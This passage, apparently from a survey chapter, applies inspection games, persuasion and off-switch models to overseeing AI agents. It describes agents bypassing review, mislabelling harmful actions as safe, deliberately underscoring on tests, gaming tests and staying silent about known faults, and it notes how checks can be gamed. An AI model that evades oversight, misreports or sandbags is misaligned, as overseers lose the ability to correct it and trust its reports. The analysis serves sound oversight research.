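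### An agent that does not ask

The main objection to the Oversight Game is that the overseer can intervene only if the agent asks. If the agent plays instead, she can't stop it, even if she sees the harm coming. Overman and Bayati chose this rule because they have in mind highly autonomous systems, where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* keeps the rule, and in its model an agent that expects no correction doesn't ask, even about an action it knows is harmful.

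This is a reasonable way to isolate the agent's incentives, but it makes the agent's actual habits of asking very important. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared what ten models said about a proposed action with what they did when carrying out the same task with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting, and one fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the drop may be because the acting models did not see the proposed action and could choose another one. Still, the language models in the Oversight Game only read a description and answered with one word, which is closer to judging than to acting, so their 99.4% may not carry over to an agent in the middle of a task.

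Clear instructions may help. When a written policy determined whether a model should ask, three of the models Pochampally tested followed it with balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%.

The assumption that nobody can intervene is also weaker for software agents than for some other systems, because a program can watch every step even when a person can't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, its coding agent passes each tool call through a classifier, whether or not the agent has asked the user. The classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the two players in the Oversight Game have identical rewards, adding such a check would leave the local alignment theorem intact, because they would still have the same value. The check would also stop some harmful actions when nobody asks or oversees,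 which would remove the worst feature of that equilibrium. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, so the check can prompt a question the agent would not otherwise have asked.

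## Overseeing an agent whose aims conflict with the overseer's

The Oversight Game's guarantees hold when the agent and the overseer have the same or nearly the same aims. Economists have long studied cases where aims conflict. Taxpayers, polluters, passengers without tickets and governments that have signed arms treaties may gain from breaking a rule, and their inspectors can check only a fraction of what they do. If the penalty for a detected violation is large enough, a few inspections can prevent many violations. This result is more encouraging for an overseer with little time than that of any other model, but it depends on conditions that an AI agent may not meet.

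### The inspection game

Dresher (1962) asked in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Game theorists call such problems inspection games.

The simplest version concerns a single action. The agent can comply, which is worth 0 to it, or commit a violation, which is worth g if nobody stops it. The overseer inspects with probability r, and an inspection catches a violation with probability d, her catch rate. If she catches the agent, it loses the gain and pays a penalty L. The expected value of a violation is therefore

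(1 − rd)g − rdL = g − rd(g + L)

Compliance is the better choice once this falls below zero, so the overseer has to inspect at a rate just above

r = g / (d(g + L))

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 9 and a catch rate of 0.8, the threshold review rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. The reviewer in the running example examines 24% of actions, almost twice as many as she needs. When the number of harmful actions was fixed at 50 a day, regardless of her reviews, her 240 daily reviews stopped fewer than 10. If the agent instead chooses those actions deliberately and knows how often she reviews, about 125 random reviews a day prevent all 50.

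Without a penalty, the formula gives a required inspection rate of 125%, so no possible rate deters the agent. Even if the reviewer examined everything, one violation in five would get past her, and the agent would lose nothing when the others were caught. At her actual inspection rate of 24%, the penalty has to be at least 4.2 times the gain to deter the agent.

If the agent incurs the same penalty for the 10% of harmless actions that the overseer stops by mistake, compliance becomes less attractive, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 14%.

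### What sets the violation rate

So far we have taken the overseer's inspection rate as given, but she chooses it for her own reasons. If the agent always complies, her inspections are wasted effort, so she stops. Once she stops, the agent does better by violating, which gives her a reason to start again. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so in equilibrium both players randomise.

Suppose an inspection costs the overseer k and stopping a violation saves her H. If the agent violates with probability v, inspecting is worthwhile when vdH is greater than k. In equilibrium she must be indifferent, which gives

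v = k / (dH)

Neither g nor L appears in this formula. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) states that each player's rate depends entirely on the other player's payoffs. The agent's gain and penalty determine how often the overseer inspects, and the overseer's costs determine how often the agent violates.

If an inspection costs 1 and a missed violation costs 50, the agent violates 2.5% of the time, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty from 9 to 90 leads the overseer to cut her inspection rate from 12.5% to 1.4%. She then stops fewer violations, so the number that succeed rises slightly, from 22.5 to about 24.7 per 1,000 actions. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate. Paying the overseer for each violation she catches would also lower it in this model, because she would gain more from inspecting.

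Agarwal and colleagues derive the same pattern for their two AI systems. At equilibrium, the rate of wrong answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, including its penalty for false alarms, while the audit rate depends on the solver's payoffs. They add that two systems that learn by small steps will not in general settle at this equilibrium, so the formulas may not describe what happens in training.

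### What commitment changes

The outcome is very different if the overseer can bind herself to an inspection rate and the agent knows it. With the same costs as before:

| | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate, no commitment | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Violation rate, no commitment | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Overseer's cost per action, no commitment | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Inspection rate, with commitment | just over 12.5% | just over 1.4% |
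| Violation rate, with commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer's cost per action, with commitment | about 0.125 | about 0.014 |

The overseer inspects about as often as before, but the agent now complies, and her losses fall by at least 90%. A harsher penalty also becomes useful because it lets her promise fewer inspections.

*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds the same thing when an inspector has to ration inspections over time. Suppose there are two events, one inspection and at most one violation, and the other side loses as much from a caught violation as it gains from a missed one. The inspector should check the first event with a probability of only one in three, because an unused inspection deters a violation at the second. If she commits to this probability, the other side complies until she has used her inspection, and then violates. Similarly, if a reviewer uses all 240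 reviews by lunchtime and the agent can count them, the reviewer can't deter violations in the afternoon.

Deterrence also depends on what the agent believes. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), when the overseer hides her inspection policy or does not commit to one, people respond to the rate they expect. In the example above, deterring an agent that expects half the true rate would require an inspection rate of 25% instead of 12.5%.

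A human reviewer will find it hard to keep a commitment to inspect. After a month without violations, each further inspection seems like a waste of time, and in the model it is one when considered on its own. Software can help by selecting actions at random and holding each one until the reviewer decides, but it cannot make the reviewer examine them carefully.

### Which reports to check

An overseer often sees only what the agent reports. Avenhaus and colleagues include such cases among inspection games because an inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal a violation. The economist Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification shows how such an overseer can limit checking.

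In Townsend's setting, a borrower sees how much a project earned, but the lender must pay for an audit to find out. Suppose the contract requires a repayment of 40, and the lender audits any report below 40 and takes everything the project earned. A borrower who earned 70 would lose all of it by reporting 30, so he repays 40 and keeps 30. The lender never has to audit reports above 40, because the repayment is the same for all of them. This is an ordinary debt contract, and the model helps explain why debt is so common.

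An overseer should check the reports that would release the agent from an obligation. An agent that calls an action routine, and so avoids review, is like a borrower who claims to have earned little. An agent that asks for review gains nothing by exaggerating the risk, unless it wants to use up the overseer's time. But in the running case the agent would call most actions routine, and she cannot check all of those reports, so she has to check a random sample.

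*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) derives the best random audits for an agency that commits to an audit rate for each type of claim, assuming that claimants respond in whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. In one example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs the agency 1, and a false claimant pays 4 if caught. An applicant who qualifies for 1 can expect 2 − 4p from claiming 2, where p is the audit rate for that claim, and receives 1 for telling the truth. Lying therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the audit rate is below 25%.

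The agency's payoff jumps at this threshold. At an audit rate of 20%, everyone claims the larger payment and the agency's payoff is 0.2, while at 30% everyone tells the truth and it is 1.85. The payoff approaches 1.875 as the rate falls toward 25%, but no rate is exactly optimal, because applicants are indifferent at exactly 25% and may all lie. An overseer who is unsure of the agent's gain from lying should therefore audit somewhat more than seems necessary, since a few unnecessary audits reduce the payoff far less than auditing below the threshold does.

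Das and colleagues also study a fixed audit budget. In their example with 1,000 applicants, the agency needs about 125 audits when everyone reports honestly, a quarter of the 500 claims for the larger payment. However, it must have capacity for more than 250 audits, even though it will use only half of that capacity. With a budget of 125, if all 1,000 applicants claimed the larger payment, the agency could audit only an eighth of the claims, and everyone who lied would gain by lying. Similarly, a reviewer who can comfortably handle the workload while an agent behaves well may have too little capacity to deter it from misbehaving.

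When each audit has a cost and penalties rise no more than proportionally with payments, a policy that reacts to the pattern of claims does no better than fixed audit rates. A higher penalty or a lower audit cost never hurts the agency, provided it can commit to an audit rate. If the penalty doubles, for example, the agency can halve that rate without changing anyone's behaviour.

### How much verification firms buy

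The firms that deploy agents decide how much checking to pay for, and their interests differ from the public's. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, they raise the probability of a loss that destroys part of everyone's output.

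Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which reduces the weight the agent gives to the score. Under Pinter's formula, cutting this weight to a quarter costs four times as much as halving it.

A firm may buy too little verification because part of the benefit goes to others. Verification reduces diversion by the firm's agent, which lowers the risk of a common loss for the whole economy, but the firm ignores this wider benefit when it decides how much to spend.

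Firms may also spend too much on verification. If one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and wages don't change. If all firms verify more, production expands and competition for workers raises wages. Useful AI work depends on those workers, so it becomes less profitable, and the agents shift some capacity back to raising the score. Each firm takes wages as given and therefore overestimates what its own spending will achieve. Pinter finds that people would gain from a small coordinated cut in verification when there is no common risk, but that the net effect could be positive or negative when there is one.

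Moving a little of every firm's spending from AI capacity to verification would have a clearer effect. It would reduce diversion and the common risk without a loss of useful output, and people would be better off. These results describe a stylised economy with one sector. Pinter estimated the magnitudes by asking four language models for plausible parameters. For the basic economic model, their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. These estimates are of little use in deciding how much verification a real firm should buy.

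### What a biased agent would tell its reviewer

An overseer cannot always audit an agent's report before making a decision. Suppose a task requires a budget between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows the required amount and wants to spend $10 more than that. If the overseer believed the agent's figures, the agent would add $10 to them. If she subtracted $10 to compensate, it would add $20, so no exact figure it reports is credible.

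The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that vague reports can still carry information when they are cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender can choose without direct penalty and that nobody can verify. In this example, the agent can say "small" when the task requires less than $30 and "large" otherwise, and the overseer grants $15 or $65, the averages of the two ranges. At $30, the agent wants $40, which is equally far from both grants, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. A larger bias makes the reports less informative, and once it reaches $25 the overseer learns nothing from them.

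She could instead let the agent decide within limits, an approach that goes back to Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply it to AI agents, with a cap that can stand for a spending limit or a limit on permissions. In their version of this problem, the best cap is the top of the range minus the bias, so an agent that wants $10 too much may spend up to $90. The table compares the methods by their typical error, the square root of the average squared difference between what the agent spends and what the task requires:

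| Agent's bias | Agent reports, overseer decides | Agent decides freely | Agent decides up to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $17.6 | $10.0 | $9.3 |
| $25 | $28.9 | $25.0 | $20.4 |
| $50 | $28.9 | $50.0 | $28.9 |

With a bias of $10, the overseer does better to let the agent spend what it likes than to ask what it needs and decide herself, because she loses most of the agent's knowledge if she keeps the decision. The cap improves the result a little more by limiting overspending on the most expensive tasks. With a bias of $50, the agent always spends up to the cap, so its knowledge is of no use to her.

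The overseer may not know the agent's bias. Bergemann and colleagues consider a designer who tests agents and then sets each one's cap by its score. Agents can deliberately score below their ability but cannot score above it. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can give higher scorers looser caps and do as well as if it knew each agent's bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the ideal caps would tighten as scores rise, so capable agents would underperform to avoid them. The designer can then do no better than giving every agent the same cap, and the tests don't help set it.

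### Persuasion with true statistics

An agent can mislead even a reviewer who knows exactly how it reports. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in 2011 as Bayesian persuasion. Unlike in cheap talk, the sender (here, the agent) commits to a reporting rule before learning the facts.

Suppose the reviewer has to rely on the agent's labels for the day's 1,000 actions, 50 of which are harmful. She loses 1 for each harmless action she stops and 50 for each harmful one she approves, the higher of Turan's two figures. Without labels she would stop everything and lose 950, because approving everything would mean a loss of 2,500.

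Honest labels would let the reviewer approve the 950 harmless actions without loss. An agent that wants as many approvals as possible would instead label all 950 harmless actions "safe", along with 19 of the 50 harmful ones. The reviewer knows this rule but cannot tell which 19 are harmful. If she approves all 969, she loses 19 × 50 = 950. If she stops them, she also loses 950, so she is just willing to approve. The labels raise the agent's approvals from 0 to 969 but leave the reviewer no better off than she would be without them.

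Commitment can help the overseer here too. If she announces that she will approve nothing unless fewer than 5 in 1,000 "safe" labels are wrong, the agent's best reply is to mislabel only 4 harmful actions, and her loss falls to 200. But the agent must believe the threat. Faced with 10 wrong labels, she would lose 500 by approving and 950 by refusing, so an agent that doubts she would refuse will mislabel more than 4.

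The example requires a fixed rule that the reviewer knows. A trained model's reporting habits may approximate such a rule if she can measure them on past cases. If the agent can change its labels at will, it will label everything safe, and she will go back to stopping everything.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI agent

Deterrence requires a consequence that changes the agent's behaviour. People fear fines and prison, but an AI agent owns no money. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares AI agents with the human agents studied in economics and law, and doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

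The closest equivalent of a fine is a training update that makes the behaviour less likely. Bergemann and colleagues point out that training rewards need not cost anything and have no upper limit, whereas a person can lose only what they own. With a penalty of 99 times the gain, the formula gives an inspection rate of only 1.25%.

However, if a deployed agent's weights are frozen and nothing in its training made it sensitive to being caught, L is zero during deployment, and no review rate deters it. Review can then only stop the harmful actions it catches, and the incentive view leads to the same conclusion as the information view. A company could threaten to withdraw the agent's permissions, but this works only if the agent's behaviour depends on what it will be able to do later. Training an agent to value its future access would make losing permissions a penalty, but it would also give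 the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

Penalties work more normally when a company sells the agent's services, because the company can lose money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a seller that chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend. The buyer sees only the quality of the output, not these choices, and pays the seller a share of the output's value. If the share is too low, the seller uses the cheaper model; above some threshold, it may switch to the better one. With a single model, the buyer's best share is the square root of the smallest share for which the seller would do any work. If that minimum is 4%, the buyer should offer 20%, and quality reaches 80% of the model's maximum. The contract affects the agent only through the seller's choices.

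### Training in place of a contract

Training can change an agent's aims, whereas a contract takes the other party's aims as given and changes the consequences of its actions. If training reduced the agent's gain from violations to zero, the overseer would have nothing to deter. But designers cannot determine this gain by inspecting a trained model, and the reward they choose may produce aims they did not intend.

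Agarwal and colleagues tested whether better-chosen rewards help. One copy of a language model with 7 billion parameters wrote a program or declined to answer, and another either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. An outer procedure switched between eight reward schemes based on how well each had served the designers' ranking of outcomes. During training, the share of wrong programs on held-out problems fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Under two fixed reward schemes, it stayed at about 60%.

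On a separate set of programming problems, the adaptively trained model gave wrong answers 56.8% of the time, against 84.0% for a model trained with one of the fixed schemes. It also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so part of the difference could be chance. Still, deterrence theory would predict more abstentions and fewer solved problems when a penalty also discourages useful attempts. Even in this small system, the designers had to keep adjusting the rewards, as parties to a long-term contract have to renegotiate it.

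### Why the contract is always incomplete

Every model in this section assumes that the overseer can define a violation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2018 that AI designers face the same difficulty as people who write contracts, which never cover every situation. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract does not mention it, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes lacks this guidance unless its designers find a way to supply it.

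Modern language models have learned much about human customs from text, so they may know that people want the vase left standing. But they may not act on that knowledge when the reward favors something else. Kolt gives an example that leaves more unspecified, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not specify which platforms the agent may use, what it must disclose, when it should ask for consent or whether it may hire other agents.

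A larger penalty does not fill these gaps, because it applies only to what someone has defined and can detect. Bergemann and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, which cannot depend on anything the evaluator is unable to observe. If the evaluator sees neither what the agent did nor the circumstances it faced, rewards are futile, and if it sees both exactly, the designer can obtain the ideal outcome. Some economists instead look for contracts that remain safe when the agent has options the designer never thought of.

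Most oversight falls between these extremes. In the earlier example of a command that deletes a folder, an evaluator that does not check for a backup has to give the same reward whether or not one exists. A penalty high enough to protect a customer's records therefore also stops the agent from deleting temporary files.

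## When the agent and the overseer know different things

Even when an agent and its overseer want the same thing, the agent may not defer to her if it knows something she doesn't. In the original off-switch game, an agent that shares the overseer's payoffs accepts review because she knows everything that matters to the decision. But a software agent that has read a codebase, or a robot that has inspected a shelf, often has information that the overseer lacks.

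### The partially observable off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) models an agent and an overseer who each receive their own observation, which depends on a randomly chosen state of the world. The agent then acts, waits for the overseer's decision or switches itself off, as in the original game. Garber and colleagues look for optimal play, meaning the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

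In their main example, the overseer wants to delete some files, and the agent writes code to do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code is compatible with only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
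| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the agent always waits, the overseer learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running unknown code has an average payoff of −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0, the average payoff is +2, so she allows it. The average payoff across the two versions is 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. The overseer's rule stays the same, but they both now also gain 3 from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have stopped. The average payoff rises to 1.75, the highest that any pair of strategies can achieve. So the agent bypasses a perfectly rational overseer half the time, although it wants exactly what she wants. If it could tell her which code it had written, it would always ask first, she would stop both bad combinations, and the average would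 be 2.

Garber and colleagues also prove two general results. If the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent has observed, as in the original game, the agent can always defer without lowering the payoff. If the agent knows everything relevant that the overseer knows, including what she wants, it never needs to defer, because her review adds nothing.

### When better information reduces deference

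Giving either side more information never lowers the payoff from optimal play. It is tempting to conclude that a better-informed overseer will receive more requests, but this is false. In a variant of the example, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the agent writes one of two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

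Suppose the overseer can see only the first digit of the version number. She then stops all code on 1.0 and 1.1, where it loses 0.75 on average, and allows it on 2.0. The agent does best by waiting every time, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If the overseer can see the whole version number, she can also allow code on version 1.1, which gains 3 when the code is type B. But when the code is type A, this rule stops it on 1.0, where it would help, and allows it on 1.1, where it does harm. The agent therefore runs type A code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1.17 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues show that an agent may also defer less after it loses information. A designer therefore can't judge whether oversight has improved by counting how often the agent asks.

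The results are similar when both sides can send messages before the agent chooses, and sending them doesn't reduce the payoff. A larger set of possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, since the players can ignore the extra ones. If the agent can report everything it has observed, it can always defer. But a channel too limited for a full report can make the agent defer less than it would with no channel.

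A small example shows how. An agent has prepared one of three reports, and only the overseer knows which of four clients would receive it. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and not sending the report is worth 0:

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Client 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Client 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Client 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the agent always waits, and the overseer allows only reports to client 4. The average payoff is 2.5.

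If the agent can now attach one of two labels to its request, the labels are best used to tell report A from report B, because confusing them loses so much value. That leaves no label for report C. If the agent submitted report C under the label for A, the overseer would allow it for clients 1 and 4, for a total of 8 across the four clients. Sending it without asking gives a total of 9, so the agent now does that, and the average rises to 3.25. With a third label, the agent would go back to asking every time, and the average would be about 3.58. Approval prompts that reduce an agent's findings to a short category are narrow channels of this kind.

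Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who ignores that the agent chose to wait. For her, more information can lower the payoff. Suppose she allows a group of actions because they are good on average, while the agent drops the bad ones before they reach her. If she learns to distinguish part of the group and finds it bad on average, she will block that whole part, including the good actions the agent would have let through. An agent that maximises the shared payoff may then prefer to keep her less informed.

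In the examples where the agent bypasses the overseer, it raises a payoff they share, so she loses nothing by the model's standard. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, and an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise such a function may do harm. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### The warehouse case

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* uses the same moves as Overman and Bayati's game, but only the overseer knows how much she values each outcome, and only the agent knows the quality of the action it proposes. In this game, the agent's failure to ask makes both sides worse off.

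In the paper's example, a warehouse operator with no technical training oversees a robot that fetches items from shelves. The robot proposes a fast retrieval from a top shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is faulty, which the operator cannot see from the floor. The chance of a fault is 30%. If the bracket is faulty, the stack topples 70% of the time, for a payoff of −1,000, and the robot drops the item 20% of the time, for a payoff of −700, so the average payoff is −840. If the bracket is sound, the retrieval usually saves time, and the average payoff is +430.

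The operator therefore expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

and trusts the robot. She would trust it even if it asked, unless she took the question as news about the bracket. A question costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask. It goes ahead with the retrieval although it has detected the fault.

Suppose instead that both sides understand a question as a warning. The robot asks only when the bracket is faulty, and an operator who minds the damage then stops it. Some operators would value the retrieval even with a faulty bracket. The robot does not know which kind it has and considers both equally likely. For an operator who minds, the average payoff rises from 49 to 271, because in 30% of cases a loss of 100 replaces a loss of 840. For an operator who does not mind, needless questions lower the average payoff by 30. The average gain over always acting is therefore 96,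 the mean of +222 and −30.

Under this protocol, asking is worthwhile if the robot puts the chance that the operator minds above 12% (100/840). The probability of a fault affects the size of the gain but not this threshold, because the question reveals the fault. An operator who does not read questions as warnings oversees only if she already puts the chance of a fault above 34% (430/1,270). Below that, the robot stays silent about any fault it finds. A good safety record lowers her estimate, which makes this silence more likely.

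The failure depends on an operator who does not infer from the robot's question that there is a fault. The inference is correct within the model, because the robot shares her payoff and loses 100 by asking, so it has nothing to gain from asking about a sound bracket. The paper gives plausible reasons why she might not make the inference. She may not know the protocol, the signal may not be credible, or the interface may not present the question as a warning, as with an approval window that looks the same for every request.

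### How the operator can learn

The model allows many rounds with the same shelf, proposal and hidden bracket condition. The operator may then learn about the fault from what happens after each retrieval, even if she never thinks about what a question means.

In the warehouse, one retrieval with a faulty bracket is always enough to make her willing to oversee, but it costs 840 on average. A toppled stack or a dropped item never occurs with a sound bracket, so either one reveals the fault. The only other outcome with a faulty bracket is a normal pick that saves no time. That outcome is twice as likely with a faulty bracket as with a sound one (10% against 5%), so it raises her estimate of a fault from 30% to 46%, above the 34% threshold.

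Learning is slower when good and bad actions have similar visible results. The paper measures her belief by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. Let L be the distance in log-odds from her initial belief to the threshold, η the average rise per round when there is a fault, and M the largest possible rise in one round. The expected number of rounds until she crosses the threshold is between

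L/η and (L + M)/η

Suppose a fault raises the rate of visible problems only from 5% to 10%, and the overseer initially thinks a fault is 5% likely. With the threshold still at 34%, L is 2.27, η is about 0.021 and M is 0.69, so she needs between 110 and 144 rounds on average to reach the threshold, and the agent keeps taking the harmful action during all of them.

This result assumes that she sees the outcomes, that good and bad actions produce statistically different outcomes, and that she updates her belief correctly. It also assumes that the hidden quality stays the same. An agent that edits files and later sends payments makes different proposals, so the outcome of one action may reveal little about the next.

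The robot can speed up the human's learning by asking whenever there is a fault, even when it expects her to trust it. In this part of the model, she chooses her response before taking the question into account, so the current retrieval still goes ahead. From the next round on, she is certain of the fault, and if she minds the damage, she stops the robot whenever it asks. Because the drawback of asking comes a round before the benefit, asking in every round beats never asking only if the chance that she minds the damage exceeds 12% divided by the discount factor, or about 13% at a discount factor of 0.9.

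In the warehouse example, the robot only loses another 100 by asking early, because the first retrieval goes ahead anyway and its outcome is enough to change the operator's mind. In the slower example, one question replaces more than a hundred rounds of harm. The paper does not determine the best mix of the two methods in general. Signalling also requires the operator to know that the robot asks only about faults. If she can then respond in the same round, she can prevent even the first accident.

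### What an agent's silence means

A reviewer can infer from an agent's silence that its actions are safe only if the agent would have reported a danger. In the warehouse, silence under the agreed protocol lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to zero. Without the protocol, the robot is silent whether or not the bracket is faulty, so the chance stays at 30%. In the file-deletion example, the agent runs all legacy code without asking, and half of that code fails. Its silence means only that asking would not raise the average payoff.

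How much silence reveals depends on how often the agent asks about harmful and harmless actions. In the running case, 5% of actions are harmful. Suppose the agent asks about 10% of the harmless ones:

| Share of harmful actions the agent asks about | Harmful share of actions it asks about | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 17% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

If the agent asks about harmful and harmless actions equally often, as in the last row, the reviewer learns nothing from the agent's question or silence about whether an action is harmful.

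Tests suggest that some agents fail to ask for much of the information they need. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks and gave four models a tool that simulated a knowledgeable person. The models asked about 14% to 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 24% to 36% of those in the programming tasks. Depending on the model and the type of task, only 26% to 57% of their questions concerned a real gap. With all the information from the start, the same models completed 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 1% to 39% when they had to ask for it. Training improved a smaller model's questions.

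The gaps in that test concerned missing information more than danger. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, for example because two records conflicted or an action carried a hidden risk. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned the warning sign and the agent continued anyway. Like the warehouse robot, these agents had evidence of a problem that the user had not seen. They may have given that evidence too little weight, and *AgentAbstain* does not show that they kept silent because they expected no response.

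The agents also didn't hold back more when more was at stake. They responded correctly in 58.5% of the tasks where acting would have changed something, and in 61.8% of those that asked only for information. When an agent stays silent, the user may not realize it has abandoned the task. In 17.8% of all runs where the agents should have held back, they did so without explanation, neither refusing nor asking a question.

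Even for one type of model, how far an overseer can trust an answer given without an admission of failure can change between training runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times by the same procedure on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Suppose a model solves 40% of the puzzles and never reports a correct answer as a failure. An answer without an admission is then wrong 53% of the time at the lowest admission rate and 13% of the time at the highest. An overseer who learned how far to trust such answers from one version could badly misjudge the next, even if both versions solved a similar share of puzzles.

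An explicit rule may make such behaviour more stable. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to use a polite phrase. If nothing in the prompt determined when to use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. If a marker in the prompt determined when to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This is encouraging for a protocol such as "ask whenever the bracket is faulty", but a model can recognise a visible marker much more easily than a fault.

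An agent may ask a question for reasons other than danger. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for a missing piece of information, ask the person for it, or continue with work that does not depend on it. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking early, because it can work while it waits, so the timing of its question depends on more than its uncertainty. The person's workload also matters. Wang and colleagues mention customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose thresholds for passing a case to a person can change when staff are short. Under such a rule, an agent may ask less on a busy day even though its actions are no safer.

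An organisation can estimate the figures in the table by planting known hazards in an agent's tasks and counting how many the agent asks about. It would have to repeat the test after each retraining and each change to the threshold for asking. The estimate assumes that the agent treats planted and real hazards alike. An agent whose aims conflict with the overseer's could ask about the hazards it recognises as tests and stay silent about the others.

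## Reviewers with limited attention and weak incentives

An agent that asks about every hazard still depends on a reviewer who examines what it sends. In the running case, she catches 80% of the harmful actions she examines, regardless of how common they are, what she gains by catching them, or how many she has already seen. Economists and psychologists who study attention drop the assumption of a fixed catch rate. In their models, how closely a person looks depends on what she expects to find and what she gains by finding it, so changing the agent can also change how closely the reviewer looks.

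### Attention as something people buy

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. They cannot take in everything, but they can choose what to attend to, an idea that economists call rational inattention. Later versions often replace the fixed limit with a price. In the standard form that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, set out, a person chooses her information to maximise

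E[U] − λ I(action; state)

U is her payoff, I is the mutual information between what she does and the true state of the world, and λ is the price of one bit in mental effort. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derived the best policy. For a reviewer who can only approve or stop, it is

odds of stopping = (P(stop) / P(approve)) × 2^(Δ/λ)

Δ is how much better it is to stop the given action than to approve it. P(stop) and P(approve) are the shares of all actions that the reviewer stops and approves, and they reflect what she expects before she looks. If information takes a lot of effort to get, λ is large, so the factor 2^(Δ/λ) is close to 1 and she mostly follows her expectations.

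Suppose a missed harmful action matters to the reviewer 9.55 times as much as a needless stop, and each bit costs her as much as 2.04 needless stops. If 5% of actions are harmful, her best policy is then exactly the one in the running case. The table keeps her stakes and her price the same and changes only the share of harmful actions:

| Harmful share | Bits she buys per verdict | Catch rate | False-block rate | Harmful actions approved per 1,000 examined |
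|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.134 | 92% | 24% | 8.0 |
| 5% | 0.089 | 80% | 10% | 10.0 |
| 2% | 0.027 | 44% | 2% | 11.2 |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10.0 |

The reviewer checks actions less carefully as harmful ones become rarer, because most checks would only confirm that an action is fine. If fewer than about 1.2% of the agent's actions are harmful, she approves everything without checking. When she does check, about 1.2% of the actions she approves are harmful, whatever the agent's rate. An agent that improves from 5% harmful actions to 1% therefore gets about as many harmful actions past her as before.

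Rarer failures lower the reviewer's catch rate in this model because attention takes effort and she chooses how much to give. If she instead had a fixed capacity of 0.089 bits per verdict and always used it, her catch rate would rise to about 95% when the harmful share fell to 2%, because the same capacity would have less uncertainty to remove.

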